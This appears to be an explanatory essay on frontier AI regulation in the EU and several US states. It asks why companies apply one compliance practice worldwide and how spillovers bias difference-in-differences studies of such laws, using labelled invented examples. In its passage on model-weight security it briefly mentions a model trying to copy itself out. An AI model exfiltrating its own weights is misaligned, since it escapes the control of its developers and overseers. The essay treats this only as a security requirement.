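# Single global compliance, the Brussels effect and the loss of control groups in AI policy comparisons

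## The rules, the companies they cover and what a comparison needs

Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union and three American states adopted rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The rules require these companies to assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, disclose how they manage that risk and report serious incidents. Researchers usually test whether a rule changes what companies do by comparing places or companies that have the rule with others that do not. That comparison is hard to make for frontier AI because a few companies supply most of the world and often follow the same practices in every market.

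California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Nevada has no such law, but OpenAI sells the same model in both states. People in Nevada therefore use a model that went through the same tests, and they can read the same safety documents online. A researcher who used Nevada to estimate what would have happened in California without SB 53 would find no difference between the two states, whether the law had no effect on OpenAI or made it more careful everywhere.

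### Four sets of rules

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, summarises the EU rules and the three state laws together. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, compares the state laws. The table draws on both and on the text of Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All four regimes measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

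| | EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model threshold | More than 10^25 operations for the safety duties; the EU's AI Office can exempt a model or add a smaller one | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California |
| Company threshold | No revenue test | Most duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
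| Main duties | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the model, track and report incidents; under the Code, also a safety framework and a report on each model | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | Close to California's, with a more detailed framework but no whistleblower provisions | Close to California's, plus a yearly independent audit |
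| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code) | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
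| Start | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

The EU threshold is ten times lower than the one in the state laws, and the EU rules also cover more kinds of harm. The state laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's Code of Practice also covers large-scale harmful manipulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks, some of them only bills or voluntary pledges, and concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any state law. The EU also places lighter duties on providers of smaller general-purpose models, who must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training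 content.

None of the state laws sets its own safety standard. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that SB 53 lets each company choose the methods in its framework and then requires the company to follow them. What the law requires of each company therefore depends on how much that company promised. Illinois will add an outside audit from 2028, but METR points out that the auditor will check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

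Some of the uniformity across places comes from the law itself, before any company decides whether to treat its markets alike. The Illinois filing requirement applies to large developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in the state. But the framework must cover a developer's frontier models in general, developers must post it on their websites, and the duty to report incidents has no exception for those outside Illinois. A company that meets these duties has no separate practice in Nevada, for example, to compare with its practice in Illinois.

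Outside researchers can see less under the EU regime. Companies that follow the Code send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They have to publish summaries only to the extent needed to assess or mitigate risk.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

California's law, SB 53, is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in less than a month. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an overhaul on 27 March 2026. The overhaul brought most of the act into line with SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

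No federal statute overrides these laws, though federal officials have tried to override them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts: an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, a White House legislative framework in March 2026, and a Federal Trade Commission proposal in July to treat some state laws as pre-empted. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, which is not a frontier law, but Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled.

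Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Their FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is still pending. One section would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting duties on AI developers. In November, however, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive, while the federal rule would replace weaker ones and apply in states that had none. Nevada and every other state without a frontier rule would then get one on the same day, leaving researchers no American state without a rule to use for comparison.

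The EU has amended its AI Act, but the amendment barely affects frontier developers. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Enforcement of the general-purpose rules went ahead on schedule. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that models already on the market when the duties began have two years before enforcement instead of one, which means until August 2027.

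It is less clear how much the EU rules constrain companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. An open letter urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. An earlier issue, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), cites a New York Times finding that the AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. It also notes that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, the stage at which some of the summer's incidents began. A study of 2026 data would measure the effects of a rule that companies had reason to take seriously but whose enforcement had only just started.

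### The companies

METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that all four regimes govern. An exact list is hard to give because coverage depends on the size of a company's largest training run. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins could cite only outside estimates, which put a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, above 10^26 operations. They expected other major laboratories to pass that threshold soon. DeepSeek's models at the time were below it.

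OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the whole Code of Practice. xAI has signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and must show in some other way that it meets the EU's transparency and copyright duties. Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and the French developer Mistral AI are also on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, which lists 21 full signatories, many of them small. (The count on 1 August 2025, according to Kroet (2025), was 26.)

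Meta is missing from the list because it declined to sign the Code, but the AI Act still binds it. Signatories can cite the Code as proof of compliance, while Meta has to satisfy the Commission by other means. Comparing Meta with Anthropic might therefore show the effect of signing the Code, but it cannot show the effect of the AI Act, because both companies are subject to it.

### What a comparison needs

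Researchers use a policy comparison to estimate what would have happened to the same companies or places if a rule had never existed. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from the outcomes of a control group, made up of units without the rule, and compare those outcomes with those of the treated units, which have it.

Researchers have some choice over what counts as a unit. It can be a jurisdiction (California against Nevada), a company (one above the thresholds against one below), or a company in a jurisdiction (OpenAI in California against OpenAI in Nevada). The last option gives the most data points and looks the most careful because it holds the company fixed, but holding the company fixed also makes it the most exposed to the problem in the opening example.

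A common method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among control units from the change among treated units over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of new models published with a risk assessment rose from 50 to 90 percent in place A after a rule took effect, and from 50 to 60 percent in place B, which had no such rule. The estimated effect of the rule is 40 minus 10, or 30 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of changes common to both places, such as growing public worry about AI. The method assumes that the two places would have moved in parallel without the rule, even if they started from different levels.

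The method also relies on the no-interference assumption, which is that one unit's outcome does not depend on whether another unit is treated. This is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). A rule has a spillover when it affects units it does not bind. A spillover that reaches the control group contaminates the comparison, because the control group no longer shows what would have happened without the rule. In the example, if the companies carry their new practice from A to B and B's share also rises to 90 percent, the estimate falls to zero, even though the rule raised the share in both places by as much as 30 points. In general, how far contamination shifts an estimate depends on how much of the effect spills over and which units it reaches.

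Difference-in-differences needs a date that separates before from after, and the EU rules have several possible ones: August 2024, when the Act entered into force; July 2025, when the Commission published the Code; August 2025, when the duties began; and August 2026, when enforcement began. If a study uses a late date, companies that prepared early will already have changed. The New York and Illinois laws both start on the same day in January 2027 and impose many of the same duties on much the same companies. California's law will by then have bound those companies for a year, so a study of the January 2027 start could at most detect the effects of shorter reporting deadlines and a few other additions.

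### How a rule reaches places that did not adopt it

The best-known example of rules spreading beyond their jurisdiction is the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the EU's power to shape practice outside its borders through the rules of its own market. She distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies apply EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it, from a de jure effect, in which other governments write EU-like rules into their own law. Rules made elsewhere, such as in California, can spread in the same ways.

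For a researcher who wants an untouched control group there are three routes of contamination to worry about, and they leave different traces.

A developer that faces several rules may choose single global compliance, which means adopting one practice that satisfies the strictest rule and using it in every market. The alternative is differentiation, which means offering different versions of a product or practice in different jurisdictions. The choice depends on what each option costs the company. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws have in effect become a national compliance standard, since developers will deploy their models in those states and across the country. This is the law firm's prediction rather than a measurement of what companies have done, and the firm warns that the states' differing audit and whistleblower rules will need separate planning. A practice can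 spread to Nevada this way without any change to Nevada's statutes.

Shared norms are harder to trace. CSIS describes governments and companies as shaping each other, with bills that mirrored existing company practice becoming law and more demanding ones failing. In May 2024, before any of the state laws existed, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that contained the core of the later statutes. If a company publishes a safety framework in a place without a rule, it may be following a rule elsewhere, copying a competitor that does, or keeping a promise it made before the rule existed. The first two are spillovers, but a researcher who counted the third as an effect of the rule would overstate what the law did.

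Copied laws are the easiest to see because laws are dated. New York and Illinois modelled their acts on California's, and Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from February 2026, had a more direct link to Brussels. It would have shielded developers from some liability if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report, or if they instead agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. SB 315, which Illinois did pass, has a similar provision for federal standards but none for European ones. When a control state passes a copied law, a researcher can move that state to the treated group from that date. But if the state copied the law because it had watched California, its companies and officials may have begun to adjust before the vote.

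## When a company adopts one practice for the whole world

A developer that sells the same model in the EU, California and Nevada has to decide whether customers in Nevada get the practices that the EU and California require. The best-known theory of that decision is in Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012), restated in her *Exporting Standards* (2014). She started from an older idea, the "California effect". Companies selling in California had to meet its strict consumer and environmental rules, and many found it cheapest to build everything to the same standard. Bradford wanted to know under what conditions this happens.

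### Bradford's conditions

Bradford's theory has five conditions, and four of them concern the jurisdiction that makes the rule. Its market must be large relative to what the company can sell elsewhere. American car makers, who sold almost no cars in the EU, barely reacted to an EU directive on scrapped vehicles, while Korean and Japanese makers, who had many European customers, adapted. The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning expertise and the power to punish or exclude companies that do not comply, and the political will to set stricter rules than others do. Finally, it must regulate something that cannot easily move away, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. Consumers mostly stay where they are, for example, while capital can leave a country that taxes it heavily.

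The AI Act regulates an inelastic target in this sense. It covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are established, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. OpenAI would have to give up its European customers to escape the Act, because moving an office would not be enough. The EU's regulatory capacity is more doubtful, because the AI Office's safety unit is small.

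These four conditions explain why a company complies in the EU, but not why it would follow the same rules in Nevada. That depends on the fifth condition, non-divisibility, which holds when the company cannot keep different standards in different markets or would lose money by doing so. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, said that this condition contributes the most to the theory's analysis.

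Sometimes the obstacle to varying a practice by market is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal could not go ahead anywhere, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the obstacle is technical. Google had trouble isolating the data it collected in Europe, so it changed its practices globally. Most often the obstacle is economic. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the product. Bradford also lists things that companies easily vary by market, such as car emission systems, DVDs with regional codes, and wages and working hours. She adds that technical obstacles may not last, since a company that has to apply a costly rule everywhere has a reason to find a way to separate its markets.

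### The choice as an inequality

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, reworked the theory for AI. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it then decides whether to sell the EU version elsewhere or make another one. They estimated that the EU accounted for at least 15 percent of the world market for AI, enough to keep most large companies there.

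Their comparison of profits for the second decision reduces to a short inequality. A company will use one version worldwide if

D > C + L

where D is the cost of building and running a second version, C is the extra cost of applying the strict practice outside the EU, and L is the revenue the company loses there because customers like the strict version less. D includes the cost of working out which customers should get which version, and of documenting both. If other countries have rules of their own, C counts only what the strict practice costs beyond them.

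The fixed cost of meeting an EU rule does not affect whether a company applies the rule worldwide, because a company that stays in the EU pays it either way. An expensive requirement can therefore spread as long as the expense does not grow with the number of customers. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate made for the European Commission that a new quality management system costs a company €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Extending such a system to other countries might add little to that cost. By contrast, a company that extended strict content moderation to more users would have to hire more moderators. Facebook reportedly had between 15,000 and 35,000 of them in 2021.

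Lost revenue is harder to predict. Outside the EU, a compliant product competes with products that do not follow EU rules, so customers can easily switch if the compliant one is slower or more restrictive. Revenue can also rise, if customers take EU compliance as a sign of quality. The loss shrinks when a few large companies dominate the market and all adopt the same practice, because they then don't lose customers to one another. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that this may have happened with the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech, which Google and Facebook applied worldwide.

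The cost of a second version depends mostly on how early in development the two versions have to separate. A developer collects data, trains a model on it, adjusts the trained model, tests it and then offers it through an app or other interface. If a rule affects the data, the company has to do every later step twice and maintain two "technology stacks". Siegmann and Anderljung call this early forking. Late forking is much cheaper. When EU rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla sent European cars a software update that limited their Autopilot system and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

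### Two worked examples

The figures in these examples are invented. Suppose the EU requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities halfway through training. The tests cost $20 million and show that the model gives too much help with making chemical weapons. The developer changes the remaining training data and finishes the run. The corrected model is worse at ordinary chemistry, so some customers outside the EU would prefer a version trained on the original data. To sell them that version, the developer would have to go back to the halfway point and finish the training a second time.

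Suppose an EU rule prohibits a chatbot from remembering earlier conversations. The developer can turn memory off for users in Europe with a location-based setting.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Correction during training | Same correction, made by a filter after training | Memory feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a second version (D) | 160 | 8 | 2 |
| Extra cost of the strict practice elsewhere (C) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
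| Revenue lost elsewhere (L) | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Is D greater than C + L? | Yes, 160 > 30 | No, 8 < 30 | No, 2 < 40 |
| Result | One version worldwide | Two versions | Two versions |

The $20 million for the tests does not affect the result. In the first column, lost sales outside the EU would have to exceed $155 million before the developer trained a second model for customers there. In the middle column, the rule, the danger and the customers are the same, but the developer can correct the model with a filter on its answers, and that alone reverses the decision. So a researcher cannot tell from the text of a rule alone whether it will spread, because that also depends on how companies comply, which can change from one generation of models to the next.

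### What a developer can split by jurisdiction

Training data is the hardest thing to split by region. If a developer leaves out a collection of books because of the copyright policy that the EU requires, users in Nevada also get a model trained without those books. Siegmann and Anderljung describe one kind of data rule that would have the opposite effect. The draft AI Act would have required makers of high-risk systems to use data suited to the place where the system would be used. If regulators had read this as a demand to train only on European data, companies would have needed a separate model for Europe and would have had less reason to follow the EU's other rules elsewhere.

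Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are almost as hard to split, because the results apply wherever the company sells the model. The Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model, according to METR, and it generally expects developers to bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model. A developer that does this for the EU has also done it for the same model in the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung think that companies may feel compelled to fix a fault everywhere once EU procedures reveal it, partly because an American court could hold that they knew about it. They also see a risk that some companies would separate their products to avoid this. A developer can still split its response to a bad result, since it can run a filter in one country and leave it off in another.

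A developer would gain little by securing its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, differently in different regions. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The Code requires signatories to protect the weights at least against outside attackers who do not work for a state, and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. Guarding only the servers in Ireland would not meet that requirement if a thief could copy the same file from a server in Texas.

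A company can easily write separate documents for different jurisdictions, but the practices they describe may be harder to separate. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes the choice a compliance team faces when preparing its first model report under the Code. The team can write for Europe alone or write something that regulators elsewhere can also accept. A second safety framework costs very little compared with a second training run. But both frameworks may describe the same tests by the same staff, so a difference between the documents is weak evidence that the company treats the two places differently.

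The same is true of incident reports. The Code requires an analysis of the root cause, updates at least every four weeks while the problem continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A developer can send all this to the AI Office and a shorter notice to California, but it is less likely to monitor for incidents separately in each market. To report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, it needs staff who notice one that quickly, and they will probably be watching the same systems for every market.

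Developers can also easily release a model on different dates in different regions. Signatories must send the AI Office a report before they place a model on the EU market, so a developer could launch in the United States while it finishes the report and lose only some weeks of European sales. Europeans would then get the same model, so the only lasting difference would be the release date.

Product features are the easiest practices to vary by region, but companies do not always make two versions even when the cost is low. The AI Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The policy researcher Alex Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), expected websites to add this notice worldwide, because adding it is trivial and avoiding it elsewhere is hardly worth building a separate European chatbot. He thought phone apps might differ, since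 companies already make many of them country by country. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure about websites. A site can show the notice only to European visitors almost as easily as to everyone, so they thought the outcome would depend on whether customers elsewhere came to expect it. The inequality gives no useful prediction when D, C and L are all close to zero.

Developers can also vary the system prompt, the standing instructions in ordinary language that a model receives before the user's question. A company could quickly write a different one for each country. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory evidence about how reliably models follow them, so two countries could have different prompts and see much the same behaviour. They also warn that companies may apply one jurisdiction's instructions broadly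 to keep their operations simple, which would subject people elsewhere to rules their governments never adopted.

### When several rules are strict in different ways

The inequality assumes that a product that complies with the EU's rules also complies with everyone else's. Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge that this is a simplification. It does not hold for the frontier rules. The EU covers more kinds of harm than the American states do, but California requires companies to publish more, and New York and Illinois will soon add their own requirements.

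Bradford wrote that if one country is stricter on one point and another country on a different point, companies that cannot separate their markets may end up with a stricter practice than any single regulator required. If E is the set of everything the EU requires and S is the set of everything California requires, the worldwide practice is their union, E ∪ S. This applies only to the parts of a practice that a company does not split between markets, and only if the requirements are compatible. If one law required a developer to publish a test result and another required it to keep the result secret, the developer could comply with both only by treating the two places differently.

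No single law is "the treatment" for a company in this position. Suppose California repealed SB 53. A developer that had signed the Code would still have to assess its models for catastrophic risks, keep a safety framework and report serious incidents to the AI Office. It could stop publishing the full framework and stop sending California summaries of the risks from internal use, at least until New York's similar law took effect. A study of the repeal could detect only changes in these two practices, which are the parts of S that are not in E. Unchanged testing would not show that SB 53 had no influence on the developer's testing, because either law might have been enough to produce it.

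The laws overlap heavily. CSIS found four measures, including a safety framework, that recur across American state bills and international rules. A later law that repeats these measures has less left to change in what companies do.

### The case against a Brussels effect in AI

Engler argued that the AI Act would have a global impact but only a limited Brussels effect. He accepted that it would change products such as medical devices, whose makers prefer one production line, though he expected foreign companies and international standards bodies to help write the detailed rules. He also accepted that it would change large online platforms such as LinkedIn, which trains its algorithms on a single worldwide network of users and could not easily isolate the European part.

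But much AI software is more local. A company that builds hiring tools may already make a separate model for each employer, job and language. Engler wrote that code is "far more flexible" than a conveyor belt. He saw no reason for such a company to follow EU rules on the models it sells elsewhere, especially rules that require costly work on each model, such as human oversight.

This is a good argument about hiring software, but a frontier model is more like LinkedIn, because the developer trains it once, at great expense, and sells it everywhere. Engler was also writing about an early draft of the Act, which did not yet have rules for general-purpose models. His argument still matters for the products that other companies build on frontier models, where a researcher has a better chance of finding real differences between places.

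Crum (2025) wrote *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* after the Act was final and was still sceptical of a Brussels effect. He argues that AI lacks the network effects that tie people to a social media platform. Users can replace one model with another, and providers can adapt their applications to each market, so he considers AI applications "far from non-divisible". He expects a more fragmented market than the one for internet platforms, and cites the efficient Chinese model DeepSeek as a sign that size may matter less than people assumed.

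Easy switching weakens the Brussels effect because a company whose strict version annoys customers will lose more of them. That raises L in the inequality but doesn't lower D, because a second training run costs the same whether or not users are loyal. Crum's evidence about divisibility, like Engler's, concerns applications.

His other argument applies more directly to frontier developers. The Act is mostly procedural. It requires companies to assess risks, document their choices and justify them, but leaves many of the standards for later. Regulators would normally impose fines only after a long exchange with the company. A company could follow such rules in every country without becoming more cautious, in which case only its reporting practices would have spread. The same doubt applies to SB 53, which also leaves the methods to the company.

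Crum thinks that "experimentalist governance", a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, describes the situation better. In this theory, governments that face the same uncertain problem try different solutions, watch one another and copy what seems to work. The EU is one of several participants and learns from the others too. If Crum is right, finding a control group is no easier, because places without a rule still watch and borrow from places that have one, and the influence runs in both directions.

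Some evidence supports the sceptics. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that language model providers' privacy policies still use the vocabulary of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but show little influence from the AI Act. Mistral, a French company, was the only provider to refer to the Act explicitly, and did so in a supplementary document. However, companies would not normally describe tests for biological weapons in a privacy policy, and the study appeared only three months after the duties for general-purpose models began, so it provides little evidence about whether safety practices have spread.

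Almada and Radu, whose 2024 argument Crum summarises, accept that the AI Act may become a global standard, but they worry that it could spread a form of protection that does not achieve its aim. The Act is supposed to protect fundamental rights, but it relies on methods from product safety law, which they consider too limited for that purpose. If they are right, evidence that the Act changed corporate practice worldwide would not show that rights were better protected.

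### Uniform practice for other reasons

The inequality covers only one way EU rules influence other places. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* separates four things that people call the Brussels effect: companies voluntarily extending EU rules, other legislatures copying them, EU laws binding companies abroad directly, and international agreements and technical standards carrying the EU's ideas to other countries. An American company that follows the AI Act because Europeans use its model is obeying a law that applies to it, not extending that law voluntarily.

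Even when a company extends a practice voluntarily, the cost of a second version may not be the reason. Bradford notes that some companies could divide their markets but choose not to, because they want a uniform brand or do not want customers elsewhere to feel that Europeans get better treatment. The inequality can account for these motives if they affect sales, since L then falls. It cannot easily account for a company whose managers believe a practice is right, or one that adopted the practice before any law required it.

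Researchers can partly distinguish these motives by looking at which practices spread and which companies spread them. If costs drive the decision, practices that are hard to split should spread more than those that are easy to split, and the companies that spread them should have customers in the strict market. A developer with no European customers has no EU version to reuse, so avoiding the cost of a second version cannot be its reason for adopting the EU's practices. That motive also cannot explain why a company would turn off a popular feature in Nevada when it could cheaply have left it on.

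## What spillovers do to an estimated policy effect

A few lines of algebra give the size of the error that contamination causes and show that some spillovers make a law look more effective than it was.

### The bias formula

When place A passes a law and place B does not, researchers usually give each place two potential outcomes, one with the law and one without. This notation assumes no interference, because each place's outcomes depend only on its own law. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) observes that several influential recent papers on difference-in-differences never mention this assumption, although their notation depends on it.

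To allow for spillovers, write each place's outcome as Y(own, other). The entry "own" is 1 if the place has the law and 0 if it does not, and "other" records the same for the other place. Before the law, both places are at Y(0, 0). Afterwards A is at Y(1, 0) and B is at Y(0, 1). The law then has two effects:

T = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) in A, the effect on the place that passed the law

U = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) in B, the spillover onto the place that did not

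Once A has passed the law, nobody can observe Y(0, 0) in either place, so the researcher has to assume parallel trends. The assumption now concerns a world in which neither place has the law. In that world, both would have changed by the same amount, g. It follows that

change in A = g + T

change in B = g + U

difference-in-differences = (g + T) − (g + U) = T − U

The comparison removes the common trend but not the spillover, so a researcher who reports the result as the law's effect on A is wrong by exactly U. Mealli and Viviens prove this for averages over any number of units, without assuming anything about how effects travel between units. Butts (2023) derives the same bias for policies with geographic boundaries in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*.

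Suppose, with invented numbers, that independent evaluators test 40 percent of new models in each of two places, A and B, before A passes a law. Growing concern about AI would have raised the rate by 10 points in both places without the law. The law adds another 30 points in A, and a share s of that effect reaches B. The rate ends at 80 percent in A and 50 + 30s percent in B. Subtracting B's rise from A's gives an estimated effect of 40 − (10 + 30s), or 30(1 − s), points.

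| Share of the effect that reaches B (s) | Tested in A afterwards | Tested in B afterwards | Estimated effect | Average effect across A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 15 points |
| 0.5 | 80% | 65% | 15 points | 22.5 points |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 30 points |

The last column assumes that A and B have the same number of models, so the average effect is (30 + 30s)/2, or 15(1 + s). Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, call this the population average policy effect and consider it arguably the most relevant quantity for policy. It compares what happened with what would have happened if the policy had affected nobody, directly or indirectly.

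As s grows, the estimate falls and the average effect rises. A law that changes testing everywhere has an estimated effect of zero, even though its average effect is twice that of a law that changes testing only within its own jurisdiction, which has an estimated effect of 30.

### Spillovers that make the estimate too large

Some policies push a problem out of the place that adopts them. *A Simple Approach to Staggered Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Spillovers* (Fiorini, Lee and Pfeifer, 2024) describes a study of a device for recovering stolen cars, which was introduced in different states at different times and only for certain models. Thefts of the same models rose by 52 percent in states without the device. Using those states as controls would overstate how many thefts the device prevented, because part of the difference between states with and without it would be thefts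 that had moved.

The same thing could happen with testing if evaluators have limited time. Suppose they drop some models sold only in B to work on models that A's law covers, and B's share stays at 40 percent instead of rising to 50. The spillover U is then −10, so the estimate is 30 − (−10), or 40 points, while the average effect across both places is 10. This is less likely with a frontier model sold in both places, because a single test serves both, but it could happen to smaller developers who compete with OpenAI for the same evaluators.

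One policy can produce both kinds of error. Butts reanalysed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal programme that began in the 1930s and supplied cheap electricity to factories. Butts found that spillovers had made an earlier study's long-run estimates about 40 percent too small for farm employment and about 40 percent too large for manufacturing. The formula predicts this pattern if nearby counties lost farm workers, as the Valley did, and lost factories to the Valley.

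Mealli and Viviens apply the formula to David Card and Alan Krueger's well-known minimum wage study. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while Pennsylvania did not change its own. Card and Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania. Average employment rose from 20.44 to 21.03 full-time equivalent workers in New Jersey and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in eastern Pennsylvania. The difference-in-differences estimate was 2.75 workers, and Card and Krueger concluded that the higher minimum wage had increased employment.

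Most of that estimate comes from the decline in Pennsylvania, where restaurants lost an average of 2.16 workers, while New Jersey's gained 0.59. Mealli and Viviens suggest that some Pennsylvanians may have gone to work across the border for the higher wage. If employment would otherwise have stayed constant in both states, both changes were entirely due to the law. The data are even compatible with a law that reduced employment in both states, but more in Pennsylvania.

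None of this shows that Card and Krueger were wrong. Pennsylvania's restaurants may have been shrinking for reasons unrelated to New Jersey's minimum wage increase, although Mealli and Viviens note that the decline would have to be about 10 percent in less than a year. The restaurant figures cannot separate such a decline from a spillover.

### When nobody knows how the effects travel

The testing example specified the trend and the value of s, which a researcher would not know. Suppose the researcher sees only that testing rose by 40 points in A and by 25 in B. The trend could be 10 points, with the law adding 30 in A and half as much in B through spillover. The trend could also be 25 points, with the law adding 15 in A and nothing in B. Or it could be 45 points, with the law reducing testing by 5 points in A and 20 in B. The estimate is 15 points in all three cases.

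A positive estimate therefore means only that T is larger than U. Mealli and Viviens show that researchers can learn more by making an assumption about the spillover. If it was not negative, the true effect on A is at least as large as the estimate. This assumption is reasonable for a vaccine, for example, because unvaccinated people benefit when fewer people around them are infectious. It is less reasonable when the spillover works through markets, because its direction is often unclear in advance.

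If researchers instead assume that the law affected A more strongly than B, in whichever direction, the estimate at least has the right sign. Mealli and Viviens give the example of a new mine that pollutes the air. People far from the mine may breathe some of the pollution, but people next to it should suffer more.

Frontier AI does not fit the mine example well. Under single global compliance, testing changes as much in Nevada as in California, so T equals U and the estimate is zero. An estimate of zero has no sign, so the assumption does not help when contamination is complete.

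### Four effects and the questions they answer

Difference-in-differences still measures a real quantity when effects spill over. In 2008, Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out the relevant definitions for trials of vaccines and other treatments whose effects spread between people. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* restates their setting as a two-stage trial in which researchers randomly choose which groups get a vaccination programme, and then who gets the vaccine within each group.

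Suppose half the people in one village are vaccinated and nobody in a similar village is. The direct effect is the difference in average outcomes between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the half-vaccinated village. The indirect effect is the difference between unvaccinated people in the half-vaccinated village and people in the unvaccinated village. The total effect compares vaccinated people with people in the unvaccinated village, and equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. The overall effect compares everyone in the half-vaccinated village with everyone in the unvaccinated village.

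To apply these definitions to the testing law, let A and B each stand for many similar states, so that one state's decision barely affects the others. The direct effect is 30(1 − s), the indirect effect is 30s, the total effect is 30 and the overall effect is 15(1 + s). If half the law's effect spills over (s = 0.5), these are 15, 15, 30 and 22.5 points.

Difference-in-differences estimates the direct effect here. Butts calls a similar quantity the switching effect because it is the change local policymakers would see if they switched their own policy while everyone else's stayed the same. National policymakers need the total effect, which compares the policies now in place with no policy anywhere.

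So an estimate of zero could be the right answer for a Nevada legislator who asks whether to copy a law that OpenAI already follows in Nevada, but it would be the wrong answer for a Californian who asks whether to repeal that law. If every legislature decided based on the direct effect, each could reasonably conclude that its own law was unnecessary. If they all then repealed their laws, testing would return to 50 percent.

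### Groups, networks and exposure

Vaccine researchers can measure the indirect effect because people in one village do not infect people in another. This condition, called partial interference, means that units may affect others in their own group but not in other groups. Researchers can then use villages without vaccine to see what would have happened without the programme.

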